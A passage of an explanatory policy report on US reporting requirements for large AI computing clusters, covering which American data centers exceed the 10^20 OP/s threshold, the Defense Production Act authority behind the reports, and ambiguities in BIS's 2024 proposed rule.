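The Omaha figures come from Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, and those for Papillion and Colossus come from Epoch AI's list of record-holding sites. The figures for Frontier and the Meta cluster come from Pilz and colleagues, who list Meta's as the fastest in June 2024. Epoch later estimated that Google's Omaha site had already been faster for two months. Google says little in public about where it installs its TPUs, and a search for announcements missed them. There may have been similar gaps in 2023.

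When BIS published its estimate of zero on September 11, 2024, at least two sites, Papillion and Colossus 1, were above the threshold if performance is measured with 8-bit numbers. No known site was above it with 16-bit numbers. BIS's estimate is therefore defensible only if performance is measured with 16-bit numbers, or if neither Google's chips at Papillion nor xAI's at Colossus 1 formed a single cluster.

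### A site with 100,000 H100s

Colossus 1 was about as close to the threshold as a real site could be when it opened:

16-bit: 100,000 × 0.9895 × 10^15 ≈ 0.99 × 10^20 OP/s

8-bit: 100,000 × 1.979 × 10^15 ≈ 1.98 × 10^20 OP/s

xAI was about 1,060 chips, or 133 servers, short of the reporting threshold if performance is counted in 16-bit operations, but had almost twice as many chips as it needed if counted in 8-bit operations. By xAI's account, the network was not the obstacle, since *Our gigafactory of compute* describes the finished Colossus as "a single interconnected cluster".

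The company then doubled the site to 200,000 chips in 92 days, which put it above the threshold in either format. xAI's page lists 200,000 H100s in one place and 180,000 in another, and Pilz and colleagues think that about 50,000 of the chips were H200s. These discrepancies don't affect whether the cluster was reportable, but an owner's report of its total computing power would have settled how large it was.

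If xAI had announced nothing and Epoch had estimated the site's size from its cooling equipment, an error of up to 1.4 times in either direction would have given a range of roughly 71,000 to 140,000 H100s. That would be enough to conclude that the site was above the threshold for operations on 8-bit numbers, but the range would be too wide to tell for 16-bit numbers.

Google's Omaha site was borderline for a different reason. By November 2024 it had two buildings, equal to about 40,000 and 48,000 H100s. Even when measured with 8-bit numbers, each building was below the threshold, but together they exceeded it by 74%. Whether Google had to report the site under the 2023 order would therefore have depended on how the undefined term "single datacenter" was interpreted and on the network between the buildings.

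### Sites above the threshold in late 2026

By late November 2026, the largest American sites were so large that none of these doubts applied to them. The last column shows each site's 8-bit speed as a multiple of 10^20 OP/s. At 16-bit precision, the multiples are about half as large.

| Site | Owner | Main chips | H100-equivalents | Multiple of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Nvidia | 1,475,000 | 29 |
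| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | Nvidia | 1,019,000 | 20 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Amazon Trainium | 818,000 | 16 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Nvidia | 770,000 | 15 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | Nvidia | 769,000 | 15 |
| Pryor (North), Oklahoma | Google | Google TPU | 637,000 | 13 |
| Omaha, Nebraska | Google | Google TPU | 199,000 | 4 |

The first five rows come from Epoch's newest totals, the Pryor figure from a slightly older edition, and the Omaha figure from its own page. Six companies own these seven sites, so the number of companies is still well within BIS's range.

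The total number of sites above the threshold is harder to determine. In late November, Epoch's database had 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. The 94 sites outside the five largest average about 120 megawatts each. At the ratio of computing to power at Google's Omaha site in late 2024, 120 megawatts would equal about 67,000 H100s, which is above the threshold when measured with 8-bit numbers but below it with 16-bit numbers. Newer chips do much more computing with the same power.

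A copy of the database from early September 2026 also supports this. Globaia (2026), which republishes Epoch's data, appears to list the sites in order of planned size, and only the first five would have fewer than 50,500 H100-equivalents when complete. Many of the others are unfinished, and some are outside the US. It seems reasonable to guess that several dozen American sites exceed the threshold when counting operations on 8-bit numbers, but nobody has published a count that uses the order's definition.

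Smaller cloud companies now appear among the owners. In Globaia's copy, Nebius has 22,500 Nvidia B300 chips at a site in New Jersey, equal to about 57,000 H100s. CoreWeave has a site in Norway equal to 50,773 H100s, about half a percent above the threshold. The proposal would have covered the foreign branches of American companies, so CoreWeave might have had to report the Norwegian cluster. Its margin over the threshold is about 100 chips, which is too small for a satellite estimate to confirm.

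Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* described 13 large American sites, and its *AI data centers* listed 86 worldwide in September 2026. Companies built many of these sites between the two counts, but Epoch also searched more widely, so the increase is not a good measure of growth.

### How a fixed threshold ages

Pilz and colleagues found that the speed of leading AI supercomputers grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year between 2019 and 2025. The number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew by a factor of about 1.6 a year. At that rate, the world's fastest cluster would have 40% of the leader's speed after one year, 16% after two and 6% after three.

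Google's Omaha site shows the effect of better chips alone, since Epoch estimates that each of its buildings draws the same 79 megawatts of IT power. The first building, from April 2024, reached 0.8 times the threshold in 8-bit numbers. The third, from June 2026, reached 2.2 times, and Epoch projects that the fifth will reach about 8 times in 2028. If the threshold stayed the same, the first building would fall below it, but by 2028 a building about one-eighth that size would have to be reported.

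The largest sites have grown faster than the earlier trend. According to Epoch, the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, growing about 3.3-fold a year. In mid-2023, the threshold was about seven times the speed of the fastest known cluster for 16-bit calculations. In late 2026, Colossus 2 was about 15 times as fast as the threshold.

The cost of a reportable cluster has also fallen. At the price that Pilz and colleagues estimate for Colossus, 50,500 H100s would cost about $1.8 billion with their servers and network. A Rubin cluster at the threshold needs about 14 megawatts if the owner counts in 8-bit numbers, and at Epoch's typical $30 billion per gigawatt it would cost about $400 million, including the building. Most small businesses still couldn't afford that, but a young cloud company with little revenue and a large loan could build one. BIS's assurance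 to small firms would have weakened each year that the threshold stayed the same.

Biden had ordered regular updates to the conditions, which could have prevented this. BIS expected the updates to limit how many additional companies would have to report, which implies raising the threshold. If it had raised the threshold by a factor of 2.5 each year from October 2023, the threshold would be about 1.7 × 10^21 OP/s in late November 2026. Only Colossus 2 and Stargate Abilene would exceed that when counting 8-bit operations, and none of the sites in the table would when counting 16-bit operations.

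Pilz and colleagues use a moving threshold for their dataset, which includes any system with at least 1% of the leading system's speed. That would have been a poor choice for BIS in 2023, because 1% of Frontier's 16-bit speed is about the speed of 150 H100s, and many universities would have had to report.

There is also a good argument against raising the cluster threshold. A cluster of 10^20 OP/s takes the same time to reach the model threshold no matter how large other clusters become. If developers find ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations, the same hardware becomes more significant, which is a reason to lower the cluster threshold. Raising it would have kept the list short but left out companies that could train a model above the model threshold. BIS did not have to make that tradeoff in 2024, and its proposal kept 10^20.

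## What legal power allowed Commerce to demand reports?

A president needs legal authority to impose new duties on private companies. For the AI reports, that authority came from section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in September 1950, early in the Korean War. The original Act had seven titles, each granting a set of powers. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending, Congress let four of them expire in 1953, including the powers to seize property and to set prices and wages. Section 705 is in Title VII, one of the three that Congress kept.

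### What section 705 allows

The current text is in the U.S. Code under the heading *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*. It lets the President obtain information from "any person" by regulation, subpoena "or otherwise". He may require reports, make people keep records, inspect their books, premises and property, and take sworn testimony. Read literally, this would let an inspector enter a data center and count the chips, but Biden's order required only reports.

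The information must be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion," for enforcing or administering the Act. In 2003, Congress added a sentence saying that the power "includes" gathering information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. BIS relies on this sentence for its industry surveys.

Section 705 also sets two conditions for any inquiry. Someone with proper authority must first define its scope and purpose, and the government must make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. The first condition was easy to meet, since Biden defined the scope in the order and BIS explained the purpose in its proposal. The second could have mattered for government machines such as Frontier, the Oak Ridge supercomputer, whose operator might have replied that Commerce could get the machine's speed and location from the Department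 of Energy. But no agency is known to have kept such records on private clusters.

### From the President to BIS

Section 705 gives its powers to the President, so BIS needed a delegation to use them. According to BIS's Federal Register proposal, President Barack Obama delegated the power to the Department of Commerce in Executive Order 13603 in 2012, and the department passed it on to BIS. The bureau's rules for using it are in part 702 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, titled "Industrial Base Surveys—Data Collections".

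Commerce had held this delegated power for 11 years before the 2023 order, so Biden only had to tell the department to use it on AI companies and cluster owners.

BIS also needed approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which protects people from penalties for ignoring a federal questionnaire that lacks a valid control number from the White House budget office. BIS planned to use the number it already had for industry surveys. It said it conducts those surveys at the request of the Defense Department, NASA and other agencies, and asks about matters such as employment, supply chains and finances. The AI reports would have been unusual under this approval because they came from a presidential order and had no end date. BIS noted that some surveys include a few nonstandard questions, but nearly all of the AI questions would have been nonstandard.

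### What happened to an owner who refused

Willfully failing to provide what section 705 requires is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Congress raised the maximum fine from $1,000 in 1992. The fine is trivial for a company with a cluster worth more than a billion dollars, but the threat of prison might worry the executive responsible for the answer. Because the failure must be willful, an owner is protected if they made an honest mistake, such as counting in 16-bit numbers when BIS meant 8-bit numbers.

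The government could also ask a court to make a company hand over the information. If someone ignores a subpoena, a federal district court can order them to comply and punish further refusal as contempt of court. Section 706 lets the President ask a court for an order against any violation of the Act, and the court must grant it if he shows that a violation has happened or is about to. For a large company, these orders would probably have mattered more than the fine.

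### How section 705(d) protects the answers

Cluster owners had reasons to worry about what BIS would do with their reports. A competitor could use a cluster's size and location to estimate how much computing a company has, and an attacker could use them to choose a target.

Under section 705(d), the government may not publish or disclose information that the President considers confidential, or that the provider asks to keep confidential, unless the President determines that withholding it is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". An official who willfully breaks this rule faces the same maximum penalties as a company that refuses to report. BIS wrote that it would treat everything submitted under the AI rule as confidential, so owners would not have had to request this.

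One gap in the protection is that section 705(d) does not mention sharing among federal agencies. Until 1992, a separate paragraph of the section barred disclosure of a 1950s price-control office's records "either to the public or to another Federal agency", with exceptions for Congress and the Justice Department. Congress evidently knew how to prohibit sharing within the government but did not do so for other information. BIS could therefore argue that it was free to pass a cluster report to another agency, such as the Defense Department.

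The section also punishes officials who leak the data, but it doesn't protect the data from hackers. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for internet and technology companies, asked BIS to publish its security rules for the data and to provide a safer way to submit it than email. It also wanted the rule to explicitly exempt the reports from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. The reports were probably exempt already, because the Act has exemptions for confidential business information and for information that another statute protects, but an explicit statement would have saved companies from having to argue this.

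### The government's argument

BIS explained in the proposal why it considered AI a subject for the DPA. Its argument has six steps:

1. The Act lets the President make sure that American industry can supply the national defense, which includes military and energy production, homeland security and space.
2. Defense manufacturers already use AI in aircraft, tanks, satellites, radar and cybersecurity software.
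3. Dual-use foundation models could make these products much better. Other countries are working to add them to their own defenses, so American manufacturers will need them too.
4. The government must therefore be ready to make such models available to defense manufacturers. To do this, it needs to know how many companies are developing them, plan to, or have the hardware to do so.
5. Manufacturers can use the models safely only if they are reliable and hard to attack, so the government also needs to know how developers test and protect them.
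6. Hostile governments or groups may use the models to make weapons, so the government needs to know what dangerous abilities developers have found.

The third step is a forecast. For the second step, BIS cited company publicity, such as the defense company Shield AI's announcement about flights of an AI-piloted aircraft. These examples show that the defense industry uses AI, but none involves a model above the reporting threshold. By BIS's own account, few if any models in use in 2024 were above it, so the defense industry could hardly have depended on them. Still, planning for the military's future needs is a normal use of the Act, and a forecast may be enough to justify a study.

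Clusters enter the argument only at the fourth step. The reason for reporting them is that a company with the hardware could start training a large model even if it has announced no plans. This connects fairly directly to the Act, which not only allows the government to gather information but also lets it use loans, loan guarantees and purchases to increase production of things the military needs. Knowing who has large clusters would help the government decide whether to use those powers. BIS said it might act to "stimulate development" of the models but did not say which power it would use.

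The connection is weaker for the fifth and sixth steps. Test results help the government choose a model for military use, but a regulator would ask for the same results to decide whether the public should have access to a model. The order's stated purpose, the continuous availability of safe and reliable AI, could support either use.

### Is the DPA only for emergencies?

One objection is that Congress wrote the DPA for wars and emergencies, so a president should not use it to supervise an industry in peacetime. In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Grabow (2026) argues more generally that the Act has changed from a tool for wartime mobilization into a way for presidents of both parties to intervene in the economy for many purposes, under an ever wider definition of national defense. His main concern is subsidies, and a report costs the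 government and the company much less than a subsidy does, but his concern about the widening definition also applies to AI reports.

This objection is legally weak because section 705 does not require an emergency. It lets the President collect information whenever the Act is in effect. Congress can add an emergency condition, and a 2026 House bill would do so for the DPA power to control how goods are distributed in the civilian market, but not for section 705. The order's separate requirement that cloud companies report foreign customers did rely on an emergency powers law.

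BIS also uses the DPA for routine studies that require no emergency. In November 2026, according to Newsroom America, the Pentagon announced that it and BIS would survey about 500 manufacturers on the costs and delays that hold back additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing). Grabow's criticism is better understood as a reason for Congress to change the Act.

### Are clusters and models defense goods?

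Another objection is that the Act concerns the supply of things the military needs, such as steel or ammunition, and not commercial chatbots or the machines that run them. Even if the Act covers AI models, a cluster is one step further removed, because it trains a model that then goes into a defense product. The Act's definition of national defense ends with "any directly related activity", and an opponent could argue that a cluster two steps away from a defense product is not directly related.

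One argument for Commerce's authority is that section 705 of the Defense Production Act covers "any person" and refers to the capabilities of American industry, without limiting the studies to military goods. The Act's definition of national defense also includes protecting critical infrastructure, such as power grids, which companies increasingly defend with AI-based cybersecurity software. And the government has to study general-purpose industries, such as 3D printing, because defense manufacturers buy from them and can use their products to make parts for weapons.

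This reply works well for clusters but raises the question of what limits the Act has. Almost every large industry sells something to a defense manufacturer. If that is enough, the President could demand regular reports from trucking companies, farms and banks. BIS would have to answer that AI is unusually important to defense, which again relies on its forecast in the third step.

### Is a quarterly report an industry study?

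The objection with the most support in the text is that a survey differs from a standing duty to report. An ordinary survey ends when the companies have answered. Under the 2024 proposal, owners would have reported every quarter for as long as they met the thresholds, and for some time afterward. In *US AI Industry Reporting for Duty*, a client memo from the law firm Skadden, Egan, Simon and colleagues described the proposal as a change to BIS's existing survey rules. They wrote that BIS has the authority to conduct industry surveys and that the proposal would add "ongoing periodic reporting" to them, but they did not say whether that authority extends to regular reports.

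BIS called the reports an "ongoing assessment of the AI industry", and it could argue that AI changes too quickly for a single survey to stay current. xAI doubled its Memphis site in 92 days, about one quarter. More important, the statute lets the President require reports and recordkeeping by regulation, not just conduct studies, and both terms suggest a recurring duty. The sentence on industry studies uses the word "includes", so it gives an example of the President's authority without limiting it.

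But reports demanded under the wider power must still serve the enforcement or administration of the DPA, so the subject of each question matters. BIS would be measuring industrial capacity, as it does in other surveys, if it asked where a cluster is and how fast it is, but it would come closer to supervising a developer if it asked every quarter what safety measures the developer had taken in response to its tests. The proposal also let BIS ask questions beyond the listed topics. On the other hand, the proposal was a mild kind of regulation because it required only information, and no company had to pass a test or change its product as a result of its answers.

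CCIA did not dispute BIS's legal authority in its public comment. It objected to filing four reports a year and asked for one or two. Trade groups often avoid attacking an agency's authority while they are trying to improve a rule, so CCIA's silence is only weak evidence that its members thought the rule was lawful.

### What a court would probably have decided

No court is known to have ruled on the AI reports. Courts generally wait until an agency has made a final decision, so BIS's proposed rule could not yet be challenged. A company could have refused to answer the mandatory January 2024 survey and raised its objections if the government went to court.

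Courts usually give agencies broad discretion to demand information. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), a case about reports that the Federal Trade Commission wanted from salt producers, the Supreme Court held that the inquiry must be within the agency's authority, the demand must not be too indefinite, and the information must be reasonably relevant. The questions about clusters would easily have met the last two conditions because they covered three specific facts that bear directly on industrial capacity. The main dispute would have been about whether the inquiry was within Commerce's authority.

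In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (June 2024), the Supreme Court ruled that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means, so the government could no longer count on a court accepting its reading of the Act. But the Court also recognized that Congress can give an agency discretion by using words such as "appropriate". Section 705 contains "appropriate" and "in his discretion" in the same phrase.

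A judge would therefore probably have rejected the emergency objection on the text alone. The argument about defense goods would probably have failed too, because judges are reluctant to second-guess a president about what national defense requires. The objection to quarterly reports is harder to call, but the government would probably have won on clusters, since it wanted only a few facts and the text allows regular reports. A developer that objected to detailed, open-ended questions about safety tests would have had a better chance, particularly if it could show that BIS was using the answers to supervise its products.

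A judge might also have avoided ruling on what section 705 allows. A company could have argued that BIS's existing paperwork approval did not cover the AI reports, and if the judge agreed, the company would have escaped any penalty for not answering.

### Did the DPA stay in force?

Congress has never made most of the Act permanent. Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 renewals since 1950. The 2018 renewal, which was in force during the January 2024 survey, expired on September 30, 2025. Most of the Act then lapsed until November, and a series of short extensions followed. Trump had already revoked the 2023 order, so the lapse did not interrupt any AI reporting.

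| Law | When passed | New expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| Public Law 119-37 | November 2025 | January 30, 2026 |
| Defense authorization act for 2026 | December 2025 | September 30, 2026 |
| Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027 | September 2026 | December 11, 2026 |

The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), a short guide by Congress's research office, describes the first extension, and the guide's 2026 update describes the second. The third is one sentence in a long spending bill, which the Congressional Record (2026) prints in full. Trump signed the bill on September 2, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, after the Senate passed it 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48.

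It is unclear whether section 705 would survive another lapse of the Act. The section gives the President its powers while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter", which would extend them to December 2028 if the Act expired on December 11. But the Act's expiry clause covers almost all of Title VII, and the Congressional Research Service does not list section 705 among the few provisions that never expire. Under a strict reading of the clause, section 705 would end, including its two extra years. A court might prefer a reading that gives the two years some effect, since Congress must have meant something by them. Section 706 more clearly allows the government to prosecute offenses committed before the powers ended.

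Congress has also considered a longer renewal. The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), a bipartisan bill, would renew the Act to 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it by 41 votes to 0, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). In June, Representative Gary Palmer of Alabama proposed an amendment to the annual defense bill that would also renew the Act to 2031 but make no other changes to it. Neither had become law by September, when Congress needed the extension to December.

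As introduced, the bill would change section 705 in several ways:

- The words "or appropriate, in his discretion" would disappear, so the President could demand only information that is necessary to carry out the Act.
- Information for industry studies would have to be "essential" to them.
- The maximum fines, for refusing to report and for leaking confidential answers, would rise from $10,000 to $100,000.
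- The President could not use the section to obtain sensitive personal information.

Under a change to section 706, anyone suing over an action under the Act would have to go to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. None of these changes concerns AI, though another part of the bill lists it among the fields that a new subcommittee on emerging technology should consider studying. Still, the new wording of section 705 would make it harder to defend a rule like the one BIS proposed in 2024. The government would lose the two phrases that give it the most leeway in court, and it would have to show that each question was necessary. BIS could probably show that it needed to ask about a cluster's location and speed if its purpose was to measure American industry's computing power, but it would be harder to show that it needed new answers every three months.

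## What would the 2024 proposed rule have required?

BIS proposed adding a section, 702.7, to its survey regulations that would have required a company to work out for itself whether it had crossed a threshold, or soon would, and to email the bureau if so. BIS would then have sent its questions. Under the existing regulations (*15 CFR Part 702*), BIS sends a questionnaire to companies in an industry, and those that receive one must answer by the stated date. The law firm Winston & Strawn noted in *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future* (2024) that companies don't have to report anything until they receive a survey.

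BIS published the text of 702.7 in the Federal Register with a preamble that explained the rule. Only the regulation would have been binding, although a court may consult a preamble when a regulation is ambiguous. The preamble and the regulation conflict on several points that matter to cluster owners.

### Who is a covered U.S. person

The duty to notify applied to any "covered U.S. person", which meant:

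- a U.S. citizen or lawful permanent resident;
- an entity organized under the laws of the United States or of a jurisdiction within it, including its foreign branches;
- any "person (individual)" located in the United States.

The entity didn't have to be a business. BIS's definition of a company includes universities and research centers.

An American company would have had to report a cluster in any country if it held the cluster directly or through a branch, which is an office abroad that is not a separate company. A subsidiary is a separate company, usually organized under foreign law. Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), another law firm's summary, notes that the proposal does not mention subsidiaries and infers that they fall outside it. If so, whether CoreWeave had to report its Norwegian site would have depended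 on which legal entity held it. BIS could have argued that a parent "acquires" a cluster when it buys one through a subsidiary it controls, but the definition contains no test of control.

Lawyers disagreed about whether the definition covered foreign companies operating in the United States. Winston & Strawn and Steptoe thought it covered entities located in the country. Baker Botts, in *U.S. Government Proposes Reporting Requirements*, read the last group as individuals only, and the word in parentheses supports that reading. A nearly identical Treasury definition, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *United States person; U.S. person* (2022), ends with "any person in the United States" and isn't limited to individuals. BIS guidance on other rules gives a foreign corporation's unincorporated American office as an example of a U.S. person. So BIS had broader wording available. Under the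 narrower wording, a foreign cloud company could have run a Texas cluster through an unincorporated office without reporting it, but would have had to report if it had set up a Delaware company for the same project.

It is also unclear whether the rule would have covered government agencies. The existing survey regulations define "person" to include federal, state and local agencies (eCFR, *§ 702.6 Definitions*), but the definition of a covered U.S. person does not mention them. A federal laboratory might or might not be an "entity" organized under U.S. law. The question has little practical importance, because the government is barred from asking for adequate data it already has.

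### What counts as an applicable activity

A covered person would have had to notify BIS if it "engages in, or plans, within six months, to engage in" either of two applicable activities. The first was a training run above the model threshold of 10^26 operations. The second was "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster above the cluster threshold, with the faster network that BIS proposed.

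BIS did not explain how firm a plan had to be, such as whether an option to buy chips or a budget line would count, or only a signed contract. BIS borrowed its definition of "knowledge" from the export control rules, where it includes awareness that something is highly probable. The law firm Winston & Strawn worried that this definition could place a heavy burden on companies to alert the government early. But the word "knowledge" does not appear elsewhere in 702.7, so the definition has nothing to apply to and may be left over from an earlier draft.

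BIS also defined "large-scale computing cluster" but never used the term, because the reporting trigger lists the technical conditions in full.

### Dates and deadlines

The procedure had five steps:

1. **Notification.** The company emails BIS by April 15, July 15, October 15 or January 15, about two weeks after the end of each quarter. It identifies the applicable activities it plans for the next six months.
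2. **Answers.** BIS sends questions, and the company has 30 calendar days from receiving them to answer.
3. **Corrections.** If BIS finds a notification or an answer incomplete, the company has 14 calendar days to resubmit it. BIS can repeat this step until the filing is complete.
4. **Clarifications.** If BIS has further questions about the answers, the company has 7 calendar days, and it can ask for more time.
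5. **Affirmations.** For the next seven quarters, a company with nothing new to report emails BIS to affirm that it has no applicable activities. After seven affirmations in a row it can stop until it has an activity to report.

The proposed rule set no deadline for BIS to send its questions. It mentioned extensions only for clarifications, but a company could probably have asked for one at the other steps. The existing regulations allow extensions for surveys and "other" requests for information, generally of no more than two weeks, and the original deadline still applies while BIS considers the request. BIS may also exempt an organization that has been in business for less than a year, which could have helped a venture founded to build a single cluster.

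BIS estimated that reporting would take all new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year. It thought that at most 15 companies were above the thresholds. Split among 15 companies, the total is about 333 hours each, or 83 hours a quarter, which is about two weeks of work for one person. Split among five, it is 1,000 hours each. Trade groups thought the estimate was much too low. BIS didn't separate the time for cluster reports from the time for model reports, although describing a cluster should take far less work than describing a year of safety tests.

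### An example: 110,000 H100s in November 2025

BIS never finalized the rule. Suppose it had taken effect in early 2025, and an American company expected 110,000 H100s that November, all on one network with 400 Gbit/s links. The chips' combined speed would be 1.09 × 10^20 OP/s in 16-bit numbers and twice that in 8-bit numbers, so the cluster would be above the threshold in both formats. Under the proposed text, the company would have filed as follows.

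| Filing date | End of the six-month period | Filing |
|---|---|---|
| April 15, 2025 | October 15, 2025 | None |
| July 15, 2025 | January 15, 2026 | Notification |
| October 15, 2025 | April 15, 2026 | Notification |
| January 15, 2026 | July 15, 2026 | First affirmation |
| April 15, 2026 to April 15, 2027 | October 15, 2026 to October 15, 2027 | Second to sixth affirmations |
| July 15, 2027 | January 15, 2028 | Seventh and last affirmation |

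If BIS had sent its questions on August 1, the company would have had until August 31 to answer. If BIS had found the answers incomplete on September 10, the company would have had until September 24 to correct them. It would have had until October 8 to answer a clarifying question sent on October 1. The company would have filed its second notification on October 15, and BIS would have sent questions again, because section 702.7 provides for questions after every notification.

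The entry for April 2025 is empty on the assumption that the project had not begun by then. BIS did not define "developing", which could start when builders pour the foundations or when technicians install the first servers. "Acquiring" could begin when a company signs the contract for the chips. A company that signed in March might therefore have had to notify BIS in April, seven months before delivery instead of four.

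Delays would also have complicated the schedule. If in September the supplier had postponed delivery from November to May 2026, the company would have had nothing planned for the six months after October 15 and would have filed an affirmation. In January, the May delivery would have been less than six months away, so the company would have filed another notification and started a new series of seven affirmations. If it had canceled the project in September, it would have had to file seven affirmations with BIS, through April 2027, even though the cluster was never built.

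### Activities already completed

The example company took delivery in November, so by January 15 it had no applicable activity left to plan. Step 1 of the regulation covers only plans, but BIS wrote in the preamble that the quarterly reports would also cover activities "that occurred during that quarter". Under the preamble's version, the company would have filed a third notification in January 2026, and its seven affirmations would have run from April 2026 to October 2027.

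Steptoe followed the preamble and advised that companies would have to report both past and planned activities. The regulation partly supports this reading, because the general duty applies to a person who "engages in" an activity as well as one who plans it. A cautious company would have filed the extra notification, since the burden was small.

This matters more for fast projects. The filing dates are 90 to 92 days apart, and xAI needed 92 days to double its Memphis site. A slightly faster company could have decided to build a cluster the day after one filing date and finished it before the next. On the narrower reading, it would never have had a plan to report, and BIS might not have heard of the cluster.

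### Clusters that already existed

Biden's order covered anyone who would "acquire, develop, or possess" a large cluster. BIS used the same three verbs in its preamble but wrote "coming into possession of" in the regulation. Coming into possession happens at a particular moment, so a company that already had a large cluster when the rule took effect would have had no new event to report.

Expansion is harder to classify. A company that adds 15,000 H100s to an existing 95,000 would presumably have to report the cluster, because the addition takes it above the threshold, at least when performance is measured with 16-bit numbers. If the company adds 15,000 to an existing 200,000, one can argue either that it is "developing" a cluster or that it is only enlarging one it already has.

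The January 2024 survey would have covered only part of this gap, because it may not have reached cloud companies that did not train their own models. If such a company had finished its cluster before the rule took effect, it would have had nothing to report under 702.7 either. BIS evidently did not intend this, since it wrote in the preamble that companies that "have developed" large clusters would submit information every quarter.

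In *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024), the trade group CCIA called the proposal unclear about clusters that owners have already reported and still operate. It suggested that owners simply affirm continued operation. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024), which represents publishers, software firms and data companies, also asked whether BIS wanted ongoing reports on clusters in continuous use.

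BIS gave conflicting answers about how long an owner would have to keep reporting. Under the proposed regulation, an owner would have no applicable activity once its cluster was complete, so it would file seven affirmations and stop. In the preamble, BIS wrote that a company would keep reporting for as long as it "continues to meet the reporting requirements", with a simple notice if nothing had changed, and would begin the seven final affirmations only when it no longer met them. Under the regulation, the company in the example could have stopped reporting in July 2027 with all 110,000 chips still running. Under the preamble, it would have had to email BIS every quarter for the life of the cluster. If it had stopped reporting, BIS would not have learned that it had shut the cluster down, though BIS would have learned of a sale to another American company, because the buyer would have had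 to report the acquisition.

The proposed regulation would have required affirmations only from people who had filed a notification. BIS's request for comments gave a third description of who must affirm, saying that covered persons with no activities "would only be required to affirm that fact to BIS each quarter". Read literally, this would require every American citizen to email BIS each quarter.

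### Questions about models for the owners of clusters

The list of topics that BIS's questions "must address" repeats what the order called for from model developers about training, weights and red-team tests. It also includes other information on the safety and reliability of their models, or on activities or risks that concern national security. It omits the three facts that the order called for from cluster owners (existence, location and total computing power).

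BIS could still have asked for a cluster's location and speed, because the questions "may not be limited to" these topics and the last topic is broad. It probably would have asked, but the regulation did not guarantee it. The notification would not have supplied these facts either. Steptoe thought a notification could be fairly general, so a company might have complied by writing that it planned to acquire a cluster above the threshold in November.

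The omission is odd because Commerce had a stronger legal case for asking about clusters than about anything on the list. BIS would also have had to ask companies that owned clusters but developed no models about weights and red-team tests they didn't have. The bureau's announcement, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), similarly describes the rule as applying to leading AI developers and cloud providers, but lists development activities, cybersecurity and red-teaming as the subjects of the reports.

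Cloud companies might have struggled to answer on behalf of their customers. Several trade associations had made this point in April 2024 about a separate Commerce proposal on cloud customers, writing in CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024) that cloud providers do not readily have access to customers' AI training or cybersecurity practices. If a provider did know something relevant, a confidentiality agreement with the customer would not have excused it from answering, because existing regulations put the duty to answer a survey above private agreements.

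### When the owner, operator and tenant are different firms

Several companies can be involved in one cluster. Suppose a finance company buys the 110,000 H100s, a cloud company installs and operates them in a property company's building, and an AI developer rents all of them for two years.

The finance company acquires the machines, so it seems it would have to report even if it never handles them. The cloud company develops the cluster, has physical control of it, and best fits BIS's description of whom the rule was for. The property company supplies a building and electricity but has no machines, so it probably has nothing to report.

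The AI developer is the hardest case because the proposal, like the order, does not define "possession". In ordinary legal usage the word means control of a thing, and a customer who logs in from another state does not physically control the chips. But the developer has exclusive use of them for two years. It would have to notify BIS anyway if it planned a training run above the model threshold. If it rented the cluster only to answer users' requests, whether it had to notify BIS would depend on the meaning of "possession".

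BIS did not specify which firm should file or provide a way for one firm to file for the others. It might have received three notifications about the same 110,000 chips and, without knowing their locations, counted them as three clusters. Or each firm might have assumed that another would report. The existing ban on surveys that duplicate adequate data could have spared some of the firms from BIS's questions, but they would still have had to notify BIS.

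Different companies can also own parts of the same cluster. If two companies each put 60,000 H100s in the same data hall and connect them all to one fast network, the combined cluster exceeds the threshold when performance is measured in 16-bit operations, but neither company has acquired enough chips to exceed it alone. The proposal contains no rule for adding up the holdings of different owners, even when they belong to the same corporate group. A company could have tried to avoid reporting by dividing its chips among several subsidiaries, although BIS would have had a good argument that the group was developing a single cluster.

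### The penalty for a missed notification

It is doubtful that the survey regulations penalize a company for failing to send the first email. Their penalty provision applies to people who violate the duty to answer a survey or other request they have received, and a company that has not yet notified BIS would not have received one. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024) nonetheless treats the existing penalties as applying to the new duties, because 702.7 would be added to the same part of the regulations. Winston & Strawn noted that the proposal did not create a new penalty and doubted that it would have much force.

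Mayer Brown's view holds for a company that ignores BIS's questions, but Winston & Strawn's doubts are stronger for a company that never sends a notification. Prosecutors might not have needed the regulations in either case, because section 705 itself penalizes willful failures. But an owner who left an existing cluster unreported because the rule covered only "coming into possession" would have had a strong defense.

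## What did the government learn from the reports?

The public does not know what the government learned about clusters from the reports. BIS never finalized the quarterly rule, so the survey it sent to AI companies on January 26, 2024 is the only known case of it collecting mandatory reports under Biden's order. BIS has confirmed that companies answered the survey, which collected information about AI development. But it reported no findings about clusters in the three documents where one might expect them: the September 2024 proposal, the press release announcing it, and a 2025 filing that lists BIS's recent surveys.

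### How the survey worked

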